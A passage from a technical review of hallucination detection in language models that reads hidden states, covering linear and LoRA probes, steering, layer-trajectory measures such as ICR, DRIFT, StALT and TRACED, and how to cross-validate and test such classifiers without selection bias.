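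The type of training text matters too. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, while probes trained only on long answers were less than 0.05 behind on short ones. LoRA probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 when they scored text from a different model. Much of what they detect therefore can't be specific to the state of the model that wrote the text.

Obeso and colleagues don't consider the method ready for deployment. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe catches 72% of hallucinated ones on LongFact. If one entity in ten is hallucinated, it would correctly flag 72 out of 1,000 entities and wrongly flag 90. They also used the probe to stop answers and replace them with "I don't know", but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct answers. The method isn't designed to detect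 false relationships between real entities, such as a claim that a particular senator blocked a particular treaty, or contradictions of a supplied document. Errors in the labels limit both training and evaluation.

### What is left after output confidence

These comparisons are between a trained probe and untrained measures of uncertainty, so some of the probe's advantage may come from the training. Wang's experiment is fairer because it includes a classifier trained on the same labels using only output signals: three logprob measures and the model's own estimate of whether its answer is true. Wang also examined confident answers separately, because output signals should be least useful for them. An answer counted as confident if the model gave the same one in all eight additional samples. On FinQA, a benchmark of questions written by financial analysts, 15% to 23% of confident answers were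 wrong.

| AUROC on confident FinQA answers | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output signal | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Trained combination of output signals | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the end of the prompt | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The probe clearly adds information to these signals. But a probe that used only the hidden state before the answer did nearly as well, so much of the added information is about the question, perhaps its difficulty, rather than a particular mistake. Chance is also a poor baseline, because in a pilot with all kinds of answers, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3 8B still reached 0.625 from surface features of the text. On a second financial benchmark, the probe's lead over the best output signal was smaller, and for two of the three models the confidence interval included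 zero.

Carmichael measured how much of a probe's signal remains after removing output confidence, using a different target. The models process Wikipedia text, and the probe predicts each token's loss, which is the negative logprob of the token that actually comes next. Carmichael first fits a linear prediction of the loss from the model's highest next-token probability and the length of the hidden-state vector. The probe then learns to identify tokens whose loss is higher than predicted. The final measure is a partial rank correlation:

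$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \text{corr}(\tilde s, \tilde \ell)$$

Here $\tilde s$ and $\tilde \ell$ are the ranks of the probe's score and the loss, after subtracting whatever the ranks of the two control variables predict. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the ordinary correlation was 0.514 and the partial correlation was 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60% of the correlation on average. Adding entropy as a third control reduced GPT-2's partial correlation to 0.211, so the correlation left after the first two controls isn't entirely independent of the output.

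A stricter version also controls for the predictions of a small network trained on the final layer. The two measures differ sharply between models:

| Model | Partial correlation | With final-layer control |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
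| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |

Carmichael treats partial correlations below 0.15 as too weak to count. The Pythia models are useful here because their developers trained them on the same data and released checkpoints from throughout training. After 256 of 143,000 training steps, the partial correlation was 0.315 for the 1B model and 0.297 for the 1.4B model. Both fell below 0.15 at around step 16,000. The 1B model's correlation recovered, but the 1.4B model's ended at 0.106, even though the 1.4B model improved during training and became the better of the two at predicting text.

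The title's claim that architecture determines this is too strong. The three Pythia runs that lost the signal all have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, but no other size in the suite has either number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length, yet they are near opposite ends of the table, so training must matter too.

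A low value also doesn't mean that hallucination probes will fail. Wang's probe beat the output signals by 0.15 on models including the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.85 on that model's long answers, compared with 0.76 for perplexity. High loss and falsehood are different targets, and Carmichael's probes scored only 0.50 to 0.57 on fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA. The practical gain was also small. When the probe and a confidence-based monitor each flagged 20% of GPT-2's tokens, the errors that only the probe caught made up 14.9% of all errors, compared with the 13.0% that a random ranking would have added.

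### Reading a direction and changing it

Even a probe that beats every output signal shows only that information is present. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, Sadeghi and Becker added it to the hidden state while the model was running:

$$h' = h + a \lVert h \rVert w$$

Here $w$ has length 1 and $a$ sets the strength. Increasing $a$ changes all of the model's predictions more, so the directions were compared at strengths that changed its predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect. These probes were computed from a formula, not fitted by logistic regression, though both methods aim to separate the groups.

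The two-dimensional example suggests why a probe that classifies well can still work poorly for steering. Its $w$ points mostly along the second entry, while the groups differ mostly in the first, so a push along $w$ moves a state only 55% as far in the direction of the mean difference as an equally large push in that direction would. Sadeghi and Becker found that counting only the component of the push along the mean difference correctly predicted where steering worked best in all six combinations of model and concept.

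Control directions are essential for showing which effects are specific to the direction being tested. In another experiment, the researchers pushed hidden states towards "unknown" as models answered trivia questions. Among wrong answers that the models rarely repeated, the push turned an extra 18% to 44% into refusals, compared with 1% to 9% for a random direction with the same side effect. Among wrong answers that the models usually repeated, it turned only 2% to 5% into refusals. Some errors also became correct answers, but a random direction produced about as many corrections, so there is little reason to think the push helped the models recall facts.

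Steering shows how moving hidden states along a direction can affect the model, but the resulting states might never occur naturally. The deletion test described earlier is better evidence of what the model normally relies on, provided that removing the direction changes its behaviour more than removing other directions with similar side effects. Removing $w$ alone may not be enough. In the two-dimensional example, the remaining direction still separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.75, so a model could use it to behave as before. A convincing experiment would first confirm that a newly trained probe can no longer recover the label, and then check whether the model's answers change.

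## Measuring how the hidden state changes across layers

Most of the probes in the previous section use the hidden state at a single layer. Because each layer adds an update to the state it receives, researchers can also treat a token's states across layers as points along a path and measure that path. They hope that the paths for right and wrong answers differ even when the final states are similar.

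### Measuring a path

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and its values at three successive layers are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The displacement from one layer to the next, $d^{(l)} = h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}$, is the update that the layer added.

| Quantity | Formula | Value on this path |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | $d^{(l)}$ | (0, 1), then (−1, 0) |
| Path length | $\sum_l \lVert d^{(l)} \rVert$ | 2 |
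| Net displacement | $\lVert h^{(L)} - h^{(0)} \rVert$ | 1.41 |
| Turning angle | Angle between $d^{(l-1)}$ and $d^{(l)}$ | 90° |
| Cosine similarity of neighbouring states | $\dfrac{h^{(l)} \cdot h^{(l+1)}}{\lVert h^{(l)} \rVert \lVert h^{(l+1)} \rVert}$ | 0.71, then 0.71 |

Net displacement divided by path length is 0.71 here and would be 1 for a straight path. The turning angle is the angle between two steps, whereas cosine similarity depends on the angle between two states measured from the origin. Adding 10 to every coordinate leaves the first four rows unchanged but raises both cosines to 0.999.

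These quantities are harder to interpret in real hidden states. The states usually get longer with depth, and the steps between them tend to grow too. If each of 32 steps is 10% longer than the one before, the last eight account for 56% of the path length, so a measure computed over the whole path mostly describes its end. A few coordinates can also be far larger than the rest and can dominate the cosine similarity between states. For example, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but it falls to 0 if the first coordinate is removed.

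*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the large coordinates by measuring how much a step $v$ would change the logits. It replaces the length $\lVert v \rVert$ with $\lVert W_U v \rVert$, where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits, so coordinates that barely affect the output get little weight. However, a step that raises every logit equally still counts as movement, even though it doesn't change the model's predicted probabilities.

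### Simple measures are inconsistent

The easiest detector to build would use one of these numbers directly. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tried this on multiple-choice questions. They added each candidate answer to the question, ran the text through the model and measured the step sizes, turns and path length. On Llama 3.1 8B, step size worked best, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. On Qwen 2.5 14B, none came close. The test favored these measures, because the researchers used the correct answers to look for rules that worked.

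Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a version of HalluShift, an existing method, that measures the cosine distance between the hidden states at 60% and 85% of the depth of Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC on HaluBench was 0.31. Reversing the score would give 0.69, so the distance is informative, but a user would need labelled examples to know whether a larger or smaller distance indicates hallucination. The three methods below all learn from labels and keep more detail about how the hidden state changes across layers.

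### The ICR Probe

A layer's update is the sum of two parts. One comes from attention and the other from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately and is thought to supply much of the model's stored knowledge. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, try to estimate which part dominates at each layer. Their score, the Information Contribution to Residual Stream, compares where the layer attends with where the hidden state moves:

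1. Average the attention scores over the layer's attention heads and turn them into a probability distribution over the context tokens.
2. Measure how far the update $\Delta x_i$ at token $i$ points towards the hidden state $x_j$ of each context token, using $p_{ij} = \Delta x_i \cdot x_j / \lVert x_j \rVert$, and turn these values into a second distribution with softmax.
3. Keep the 20 tokens with the most attention and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

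For two context tokens, attention of (0.9, 0.1) and an update distribution of (0.5, 0.5) give a score of 0.15. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as an update driven by attention and a high score as one driven by the feed-forward network. The measure is indirect because attention transforms the hidden states before adding them, so even an update that came entirely from attention may not point towards the tokens it attended to.

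The probe averages each layer's scores over an answer's tokens and passes the resulting numbers, one per layer, to a network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. The table compares its AUROC with that of SAPLMA, the single-layer probe.

| Dataset | Gemma 2 9B: SAPLMA | ICR | Qwen 2.5 7B: SAPLMA | ICR | Llama 3 8B: SAPLMA | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
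| SQuAD | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The ICR Probe does better in ten of the twelve comparisons, and its average lead over all twelve is about 0.025. That is impressive for a detector that reduces each answer to 28 to 42 numbers. It is less clear that the probe works because it compares attention with movement. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention scores with a uniform distribution on Gemma 2, the AUROC was still between 0.77 and 0.80. Most of the signal therefore comes from how evenly the update is spread over the context tokens, and attention adds 0.03 to 0.06 to the AUROC.

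The result also does not show that the order of the layers matters. The network takes the layer scores as a fixed list of inputs, so it should do equally well if the researchers rearranged that list in the same way for every answer and retrained it. The probe's advantage over SAPLMA is that it uses information from every layer, and a fairer comparison would give an ordinary probe the hidden states from several layers too.

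### Truth as a Trajectory

Damirchi and colleagues include something close to that comparison. Their main classifier is an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to the GRU in HALT. It receives the full displacement vectors for every layer of the first token, then every layer of the second, and so on. They argue that hidden states contain a lot of persistent information about the words, and that subtracting each layer from the next removes much of it and leaves information about the model's processing.

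They trained the classifier on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested it on eight others. The table shows its average accuracy (%) on those eight with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer, last token | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM on displacements | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| LSTM on displacements, last token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
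| LSTM on hidden states | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Network on displacements, ignoring order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

The LSTM on displacements clearly outperforms the linear probe. But the same LSTM does better on raw hidden states than on displacements when trained on ARC-Challenge, and slightly better when trained on ARC-Easy. Displacements work better only when the training data is OpenBookQA, where each prompt includes a relevant fact. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that the classifier on raw states overfits to these facts. This is plausible, but it makes the advantage of displacements over raw states specific to one kind of training data.

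The network in the last row processes each displacement separately and averages the results, so it ignores their order. It scores 3.6 to 6.1 points below the LSTM, which is some evidence that order matters. But as with HALT, the comparison also changes the classifier, and shuffling the displacements would be a cleaner test. The displacements are also ordered across both layers and tokens, and the experiment doesn't test the two orders separately.

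After training on ARC-Challenge, the LSTM scored a suspiciously high 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. A classifier trained on a different task seldom beats one trained on the task itself by so much, and a quirk in the answer format could be responsible. Without BoolQ, the LSTM's average lead over the linear probe in the first column shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

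All of these experiments use supplied answers, so they don't test whether the classifier can detect the model's own mistakes. Damirchi and colleagues called the patterns "geometric invariants" in the preprint and "structural patterns" in the abstract of the version they published in July 2026. The later term is closer to what the results support.

### DRIFT and the value of the differences

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, provides a more direct test of whether the route matters. It averages the hidden states over the response at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth. Four layers make six pairs, and for each pair it records the difference between the two states, their cosine similarity and the distance between them:

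$$\phi_{ab} = \big[\, h^{(b)} - h^{(a)},\; \cos(h^{(a)}, h^{(b)}),\; \lVert h^{(b)} - h^{(a)} \rVert \,\big]$$

In Llama-3.3-70B, where a hidden state has 8,192 entries, the six pairs produce 49,164 numbers. A logistic regression turns them into a probability of hallucination.

The ablation, DRIFT-concat, drops all of the comparisons between layers. It joins the averaged hidden states end to end and fits the same kind of logistic regression. These are the mean AUROCs over 12 models:

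| Probe | HaluBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.879 | 0.669 |
| DRIFT-concat | 0.883 | 0.718 |

On TruthfulQA, plain concatenation did better than DRIFT for all 12 models. The largest gap, for Qwen3 32B, may be unreliable because numerical errors forced the researchers to re-record that model's states at a different precision. Without that model, concatenation still has a mean advantage of 0.04. On HaluBench, concatenation did better for eight models, DRIFT did better for three, and they tied for one. The paper is inconsistent about whether the ablation uses all four layers or only the first three.

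Some algebra explains why the differences add so little. A linear probe multiplies each difference by a set of weights, and

$$w^\top\big(h^{(b)} - h^{(a)}\big) = w^\top h^{(b)} - w^\top h^{(a)}$$

A probe on the hidden states can produce the same score by using $w$ for one layer and $-w$ for the other. So if the concatenation includes all four layers, a probe on it can reproduce everything DRIFT does with its differences, and can also use information that subtraction removes. The only features it can't reproduce this way are the six cosines and six distances, which are 12 of the 49,164 numbers. DRIFT could still perform better if its features made the useful pattern easier to learn from limited data, but the ablation shows no sign of that.

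Using all four layers was only modestly better than using the best single layer. On Llama-3.3-70B, the score rose from 0.898 to 0.915 on HaluBench and from 0.718 to 0.729 on TruthfulQA.

A detector that uses layer differences can therefore work well for reasons other than the shape of the path. To support the claim that the shape matters, the differences would have to outperform the raw states from the same layers, with the same classifier. DRIFT fails that test, and Truth as a Trajectory passes it for one of three training sets. Damirchi and colleagues' LSTM can also learn from nonlinear patterns and token order, so the algebra doesn't rule out that the path contributes to its performance.

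### Movement from token to token

Other methods combine the layer path with movement along the response. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, propose a statistic called StALT that needs no training. It measures how far the hidden state moves between neighbouring tokens and gives more weight to layers that change the state a lot:

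$$m_t = \sum_l w_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_t^{(l)} - h_{t-1}^{(l)} \big\rVert$$

StALT is the average of $m_t$ over every token after the first. The weights $w_{t,l}$ are the softmax of the distances $\lVert h_t^{(l)} - h_t^{(l-1)} \rVert$ across layers, so they add up to 1 at each token. A high score is meant to indicate a correct answer.

In practice, the weighting seems to select a single layer. For Qwen3 1.7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the AUROC was 0.777 with the standard weights, and putting all the weight on the layer with the largest jump left it unchanged to four decimal places. Jumps tend to be larger in later layers, so that layer may often be the same one. If so, StALT is close to the average movement between tokens at a single late layer. Weighting all layers equally lowered the AUROC to 0.725 for this model but made almost no difference for Qwen3 4B.

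The table compares StALT with the much simpler rule that shorter responses are more likely to be correct. The ranges cover three Qwen3 models, two other reasoning models (SmolLM3 3B and gpt-oss-20b) and two models not trained to reason at length (Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B).

| AUROC | Qwen3: StALT | Length | Other reasoning: StALT | Length | Non-reasoning: StALT | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
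| GSM8K | 0.81–0.84 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.64–0.68 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.54–0.59 | 0.53–0.67 |
| MATH-500 | 0.69–0.78 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.60–0.72 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.65–0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.77–0.80 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.60–0.72 |
| MMLU-Pro, other named subjects | 0.68–0.70 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.51–0.69 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.60–0.72 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.58–0.77 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.52–0.54 |

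StALT predicts correctness best for Qwen3, the family in which Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern. It predicts less well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on MMLU-Pro subjects such as law and history. For the models not trained to reason, its predictions are close to chance. Response length is a better predictor than StALT on all five tasks for both of the other reasoning models. But StALT still predicts correctness among responses of similar length from Qwen3 4B on MATH-500, so it isn't only a measure of length.

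Furuya and Tanimura interpret StALT as a sign of internal reasoning, and some of their interventions are consistent with this. On competition mathematics, turning on Qwen3 4B's thinking mode raised both accuracy and StALT. But on GPQA-Diamond, it raised accuracy and lowered StALT. After seeing this result, they suggested that recalling facts dilutes the signal over a long response, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

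### Progress and stability

Jiang and colleagues' method, TRACED, follows the hidden state at the final layer as the model reasons, rather than its path across layers. It uses labelled examples to find eight directions in which correct reasoning moves more than incorrect reasoning, then reduces each response to two numbers. "Progress" is the net displacement from the first token to the last, divided by the number of tokens. "Instability" is the average curvature, which is meant to measure how sharply the path turns. Correct reasoning tends to have high progress and low instability.

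A classifier using just these two numbers had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.87 across four models and six benchmarks. It beat every baseline in 21 of the 24 combinations, but its median lead over the better of two ordinary hidden-state probes was only 0.007.

The two numbers are less independent than their names suggest. Jiang and colleagues calculate curvature from the step $v$ and the change in step $a$:

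$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert^2 \lVert a \rVert^2 - (v \cdot a)^2}}{\lVert v \rVert^3}$$

Curvature depends on scale, although they describe it as unaffected by scale. On the path (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), the curvature is 1. Doubling all the coordinates keeps the 90-degree turn but halves the curvature to 0.5 and doubles the net displacement. Responses with larger steps will therefore tend to show both high progress and low curvature, even if they turn just as often. Using the turning angle instead would avoid this problem.

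Progress also depends on response length. A net distance of 10 gives a score of 0.05 over 200 tokens but 0.0125 over 800. If wrong answers are longer, as they often are for reasoning models, they will score lower for that reason alone.

Jiang and colleagues' best evidence that TRACED captures more than response length is how net displacement grows with the number of tokens, $T$. It grew roughly as $T^{0.82}$ in correct responses and $T^{0.53}$ in incorrect ones. Steady straight-line movement would give an exponent of 1, and a random walk would give 0.5. Some of the difference between correct and incorrect responses may come from the eight directions they used, which they chose to emphasise movement in correct responses. But that choice doesn't account for all of TRACED's performance. Without it, the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of how well a detector ranks responses,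 fell only from 0.828 to 0.813 on GSM8K and from 0.661 to 0.624 on GPQA.

### Is hallucination an attractor?

In a dynamical system, an attractor is a set of states that nearby paths move towards, and its basin is the region from which paths lead to it. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, argues that hallucination behaves like an attractor whose basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

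The experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and 61 prompts. Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each prompt and searched them for phrases that marked a correct or hallucinated answer. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. Comparing completions of the same prompt is a good design because it removes differences in topic and difficulty.

Akarlar next used activation patching, copying a single layer's state between a correct and a hallucinated completion of the same prompt, just after the first generated token. The model then continued writing. Akarlar ran 24 trials per layer, three for each of eight prompts.

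| Intervention | Hallucinated run became correct | Correct run became hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| State from the opposite kind of run, best layer | 33.3% | 87.5% |
| Same, average over 28 layers | 16.0% | 68.5% |
| State from a correct run on another prompt | 12.5% | – |
| State from another hallucinated run | 12.5% | – |
| No patch, prompt sampled again | 10.4% | – |

The asymmetry is large, but all of the controls are for correction, so the control cells for corruption are empty. When Akarlar sampled the prompts again without a patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, so as many as 89.6% could have been hallucinated. Suppose a patch only disrupted the run and made the model answer afresh. It would correct about 10% of the hallucinated runs and could corrupt most of the correct ones, even without an attractor. The 87.5% corruption rate needs to be compared with the natural rate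 of hallucination on these prompts and with the effect of patching in a state from another correct run.

The prompts themselves make wrong answers more likely. Thirteen of the 27 contain a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,". A model hallucinates if it continues the sentence without contradicting the premise.

Akarlar also argues that correction needs sustained intervention, because patching layer 20 at one step corrected 12.5% of runs and patching it at four successive steps corrected 33.3%. But the paper reports three different success rates for patching layer 20 at the first step alone: 12.5%, 29.2% and 33.3%, or three, seven and eight successes in 24 trials. The highest rate equals the four-step result, so the apparent benefit of repeated patching could be noise.

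The timing of the split is also weaker evidence than it looks. Completions of the same prompt have identical next-token probabilities until the model samples its first token. In 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed, the probabilities diverged immediately afterwards. By then, the model was processing texts with different words. Early commitment is a reasonable description of this, and it fits the forking tokens that Bigelow and colleagues found, but the divergence doesn't require a special region of hidden-state space.

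A better test would start with prompts for which correct and hallucinated answers are equally common, and use the same controls in both directions. It would also perturb hidden states by small random amounts and check whether hallucinated runs return to their original path more often than correct ones. That return defines an attractor, and swapping one run's state for another's doesn't measure it.

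## Cross-validating the classifier

The AUROCs in the preceding sections all come from a limited number of labelled responses. The way a researcher divides those responses between training and testing can change the result by more than 0.1, which is larger than most of the gaps between competing detectors. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the label, the features and the rule for pooling tokens before looking at any results.
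2. Split the data into five folds by question, person or topic, so that near-copies always land in the same fold.
3. Set one fold aside. Use only the other four to fit the scaling and to choose the layer and the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights).
4. Refit the probe on those four folds with the chosen settings, then score the remaining fold once.
5. Do the same for each fold in turn, calculate the AUROC within each fold, and average the five values.
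6. Report the average with an interval, along with the number of alternatives tried.

Each fold's scores come from a different probe, and two probes may give the same response different scores. Comparing responses across folds would therefore add noise, so step 5 calculates the AUROC separately for each fold. The layer can also differ between folds, so the average AUROC describes the whole procedure rather than any one probe. To build the final detector, the researcher repeats step 3 on all the data. If the researcher changes the features after seeing the result, the test folds have become part of the tuning, and an unbiased estimate requires new data.

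### Keeping near-copies together

Suppose a dataset has ten sampled answers to each question. If the researcher assigns answers to folds at random, almost every test question will also appear in the training data. A probe can then score well by learning which questions the model gets wrong, but this won't help it with new questions. Jiang and colleagues sampled ten chains of reasoning per question and kept all ten for each question on the same side of the split.

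Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured what happens without this precaution, using ScientistQA, an existing dataset that asks a model to choose between two scientists and contains several questions about each person. The table gives AUROCs for a small neural network that classifies answers from mid-layer hidden states. The "known" questions are those where the model had shown that it knew the relevant facts.

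| Model and questions | Split by person | Split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, known | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Mistral, known | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Qwen, known | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Llama, all | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, all | 0.585 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, all | 0.565 | 0.783 |

On the full set of questions, a probe that looks useful under a random split scores only a little above chance on new people. The paper's text gives 0.730 instead of 0.765 for the first comparison. The scores in the random column come from single splits instead of cross-validation, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps of 0.14 to 0.22. Tong and colleagues' own detector, which removes influential keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference changes, scored at most 0.05 higher under the random split.

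Near-copies can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) trained probes on NQ-Swap, which has two versions of each question, one with a passage that conflicts with the expected answer and one without. When a random split separated the pairs, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A test example in a separated pair closely resembled a training example with the opposite label, so the probe tended to give it the wrong label. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 0.56. A result far below chance is therefore a reason to check the split before reversing the detector's output.

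Many studies use stratified folds, which keep the proportion of hallucinations equal across folds but don't keep related examples together. How examples should be grouped depends on the intended use. If a system will keep receiving questions about the same scientists, a random split may give a fair estimate of its performance. Estimating performance on new people requires splitting by person, and estimating it on new subjects requires leaving out whole topics, as Azaria and Mitchell did.

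### Calculating an AUROC and its error

Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three accurate ones score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. There are nine pairs of one hallucinated and one accurate answer. The 0.9 and the 0.7 each beat all three accurate answers. The 0.4 beats the 0.2, loses to the 0.6 and ties with the other 0.4, which counts as half a win. The AUROC is

$$\frac{3 + 3 + 1.5}{9} = 0.83$$

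That looks impressive, but with six examples it means very little. If a detector's scores have nothing to do with the labels, every ordering of the examples is equally likely. The AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of hallucinated and accurate answers. The formula assumes that the examples are independent and that there are no ties. It gives 0.25 for three and three, and about 0.047 for 75 and 75.

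A reported AUROC of 0.58 on 75 examples of each kind is 1.7 standard errors above chance. A useless detector would score at least that high about 4.5% of the time. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.67, so the result is compatible with either no signal or a modest, usable one. If the researcher had tried ten independent, useless features, there would be a 37% chance that at least one reached 0.58. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 420 examples of each kind.

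### Choosing the layer

The same arithmetic explains why the choice of layer has to happen inside the training folds. With 50 hallucinated and 50 accurate test examples, the standard error at chance is 0.058. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If a researcher tests 32 layers that contain no signal and reports the best one, the expected AUROC is

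$$0.5 + 2.07 \times 0.058 = 0.62$$

Each layer adds an update to the state below it, so the layers' chance errors tend to be correlated. If every pair of layers had a correlation of $\rho$, the best layer's expected excess over 0.5 would be $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent layers. At a correlation of 0.8, the best layer would be expected to score 0.55. Searching over other settings as well raises the expected best score. Three pooling rules and four penalty strengths would turn 32 candidates into 384, and the best of 384 independent candidates would average 0.67.

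Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how large this bias can be with small samples. They generated random datasets with 20 examples in each of two classes and 6,000 features that didn't differ between the classes. They then tuned a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, to minimise its cross-validated error, and reported that same error. In 38% of the datasets, this error was below 30%, although the classifiers did no better than chance on new data. The bias almost disappeared when they used nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each training set, as in step 3 above.

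Selection bias matters less when the signal is strong. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) reports the AUROC of the best layer for each model and dataset, and apparently chose that layer using the test results. The linear probes scored 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA, far higher than choosing the best layer could produce from noise. But each test set had about 80 answers, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between layers or types of probe could easily be due to chance.

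Nested cross-validation takes little compute with linear probes. Trying 32 layers and four penalties with five inner and five outer folds takes 3,200 small regressions. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports that scoring every layer with five-fold cross-validation took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples. The paper's method chooses the five best layers inside the training folds and averages the five probes' predictions. It had a mean AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the single best layer chosen with hindsight and 0.941 for always using the middle layer.

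Choosing between different kinds of detector creates the same bias. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* reports that giving only the best result from 124 classifier variants is considerably too optimistic. The paper expresses more caution about using nesting to correct for the choice of method, because the final figure would average the error rates of different kinds of classifier.

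### More features than examples

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe on differences between layers has 49,164 features and is trained on 400 examples for most of their benchmarks. With 123 features per example, infinitely many sets of weights will almost certainly fit the training labels perfectly, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence of a signal. Without a penalty on large weights, fitting can also increase the weights indefinitely.

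Regularisation selects among these solutions by penalising large weights. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the difference between the two groups' means, which is easy to estimate but ignores how the features vary together. With a weak penalty, the probe adjusts for that variation but also fits a lot of noise. Lee and colleagues' averages over three models and three datasets show the trade-off. The mean difference alone had an AUROC of 0.834, while logistic regression had 0.928 with no penalty and 0.952 with a strong one. They had roughly 4,000 features and at least 3,300 training examples, so the choice of penalty should matter even more with 400 examples.

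The right penalty strength also depends on the number of features. Software often expresses the strength as $C$, where a smaller value means a stronger penalty, and the smallest value that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried was 0.001. One can interpret the penalty as an assumption that each weight is typically about $\sqrt{C}$ in size. For standardised features, typical scores before seeing any data would then be around $\sqrt{0.001 \times 4{,}096} = 2$ with the 4,096 features of one layer's hidden state, but around 7 with 49,164 features. A score of 7 means a probability of 0.999, so the same setting constrains the classifier much less when there are more features. If cross-validation picks the smallest value tested, the researcher should try smaller ones.

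### What a permutation test establishes

A permutation test measures how well the same procedure would score if the labels carried no information. The researcher shuffles the labels $K$ times and recalculates the score each time. If $m$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{K + 1}$$

With 30 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.03, and with 2,000 it is 0.0005.

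The shuffling test can detect different problems depending on when the labels are shuffled. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels, 30 times, and report average AUROCs close to 0.50. But shuffling labels against fixed scores gives an expected AUROC of 0.5 for any detector, so this check can't reveal a leak. Shuffling the labels before training and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, is more informative. If a researcher picked the best layer on the test set, the AUROCs on shuffled labels would then average well above 0.5.

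Yen tested whether the probe, trained on NQ-Swap, could classify claims that Qwen2.5 7B had extracted from biographies containing a deliberately altered year. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. The probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 at the best of 21 layers. To account for the search over layers, Yen compared this score with the highest AUROC at any layer after each of 2,000 shuffles, and no shuffle matched it.

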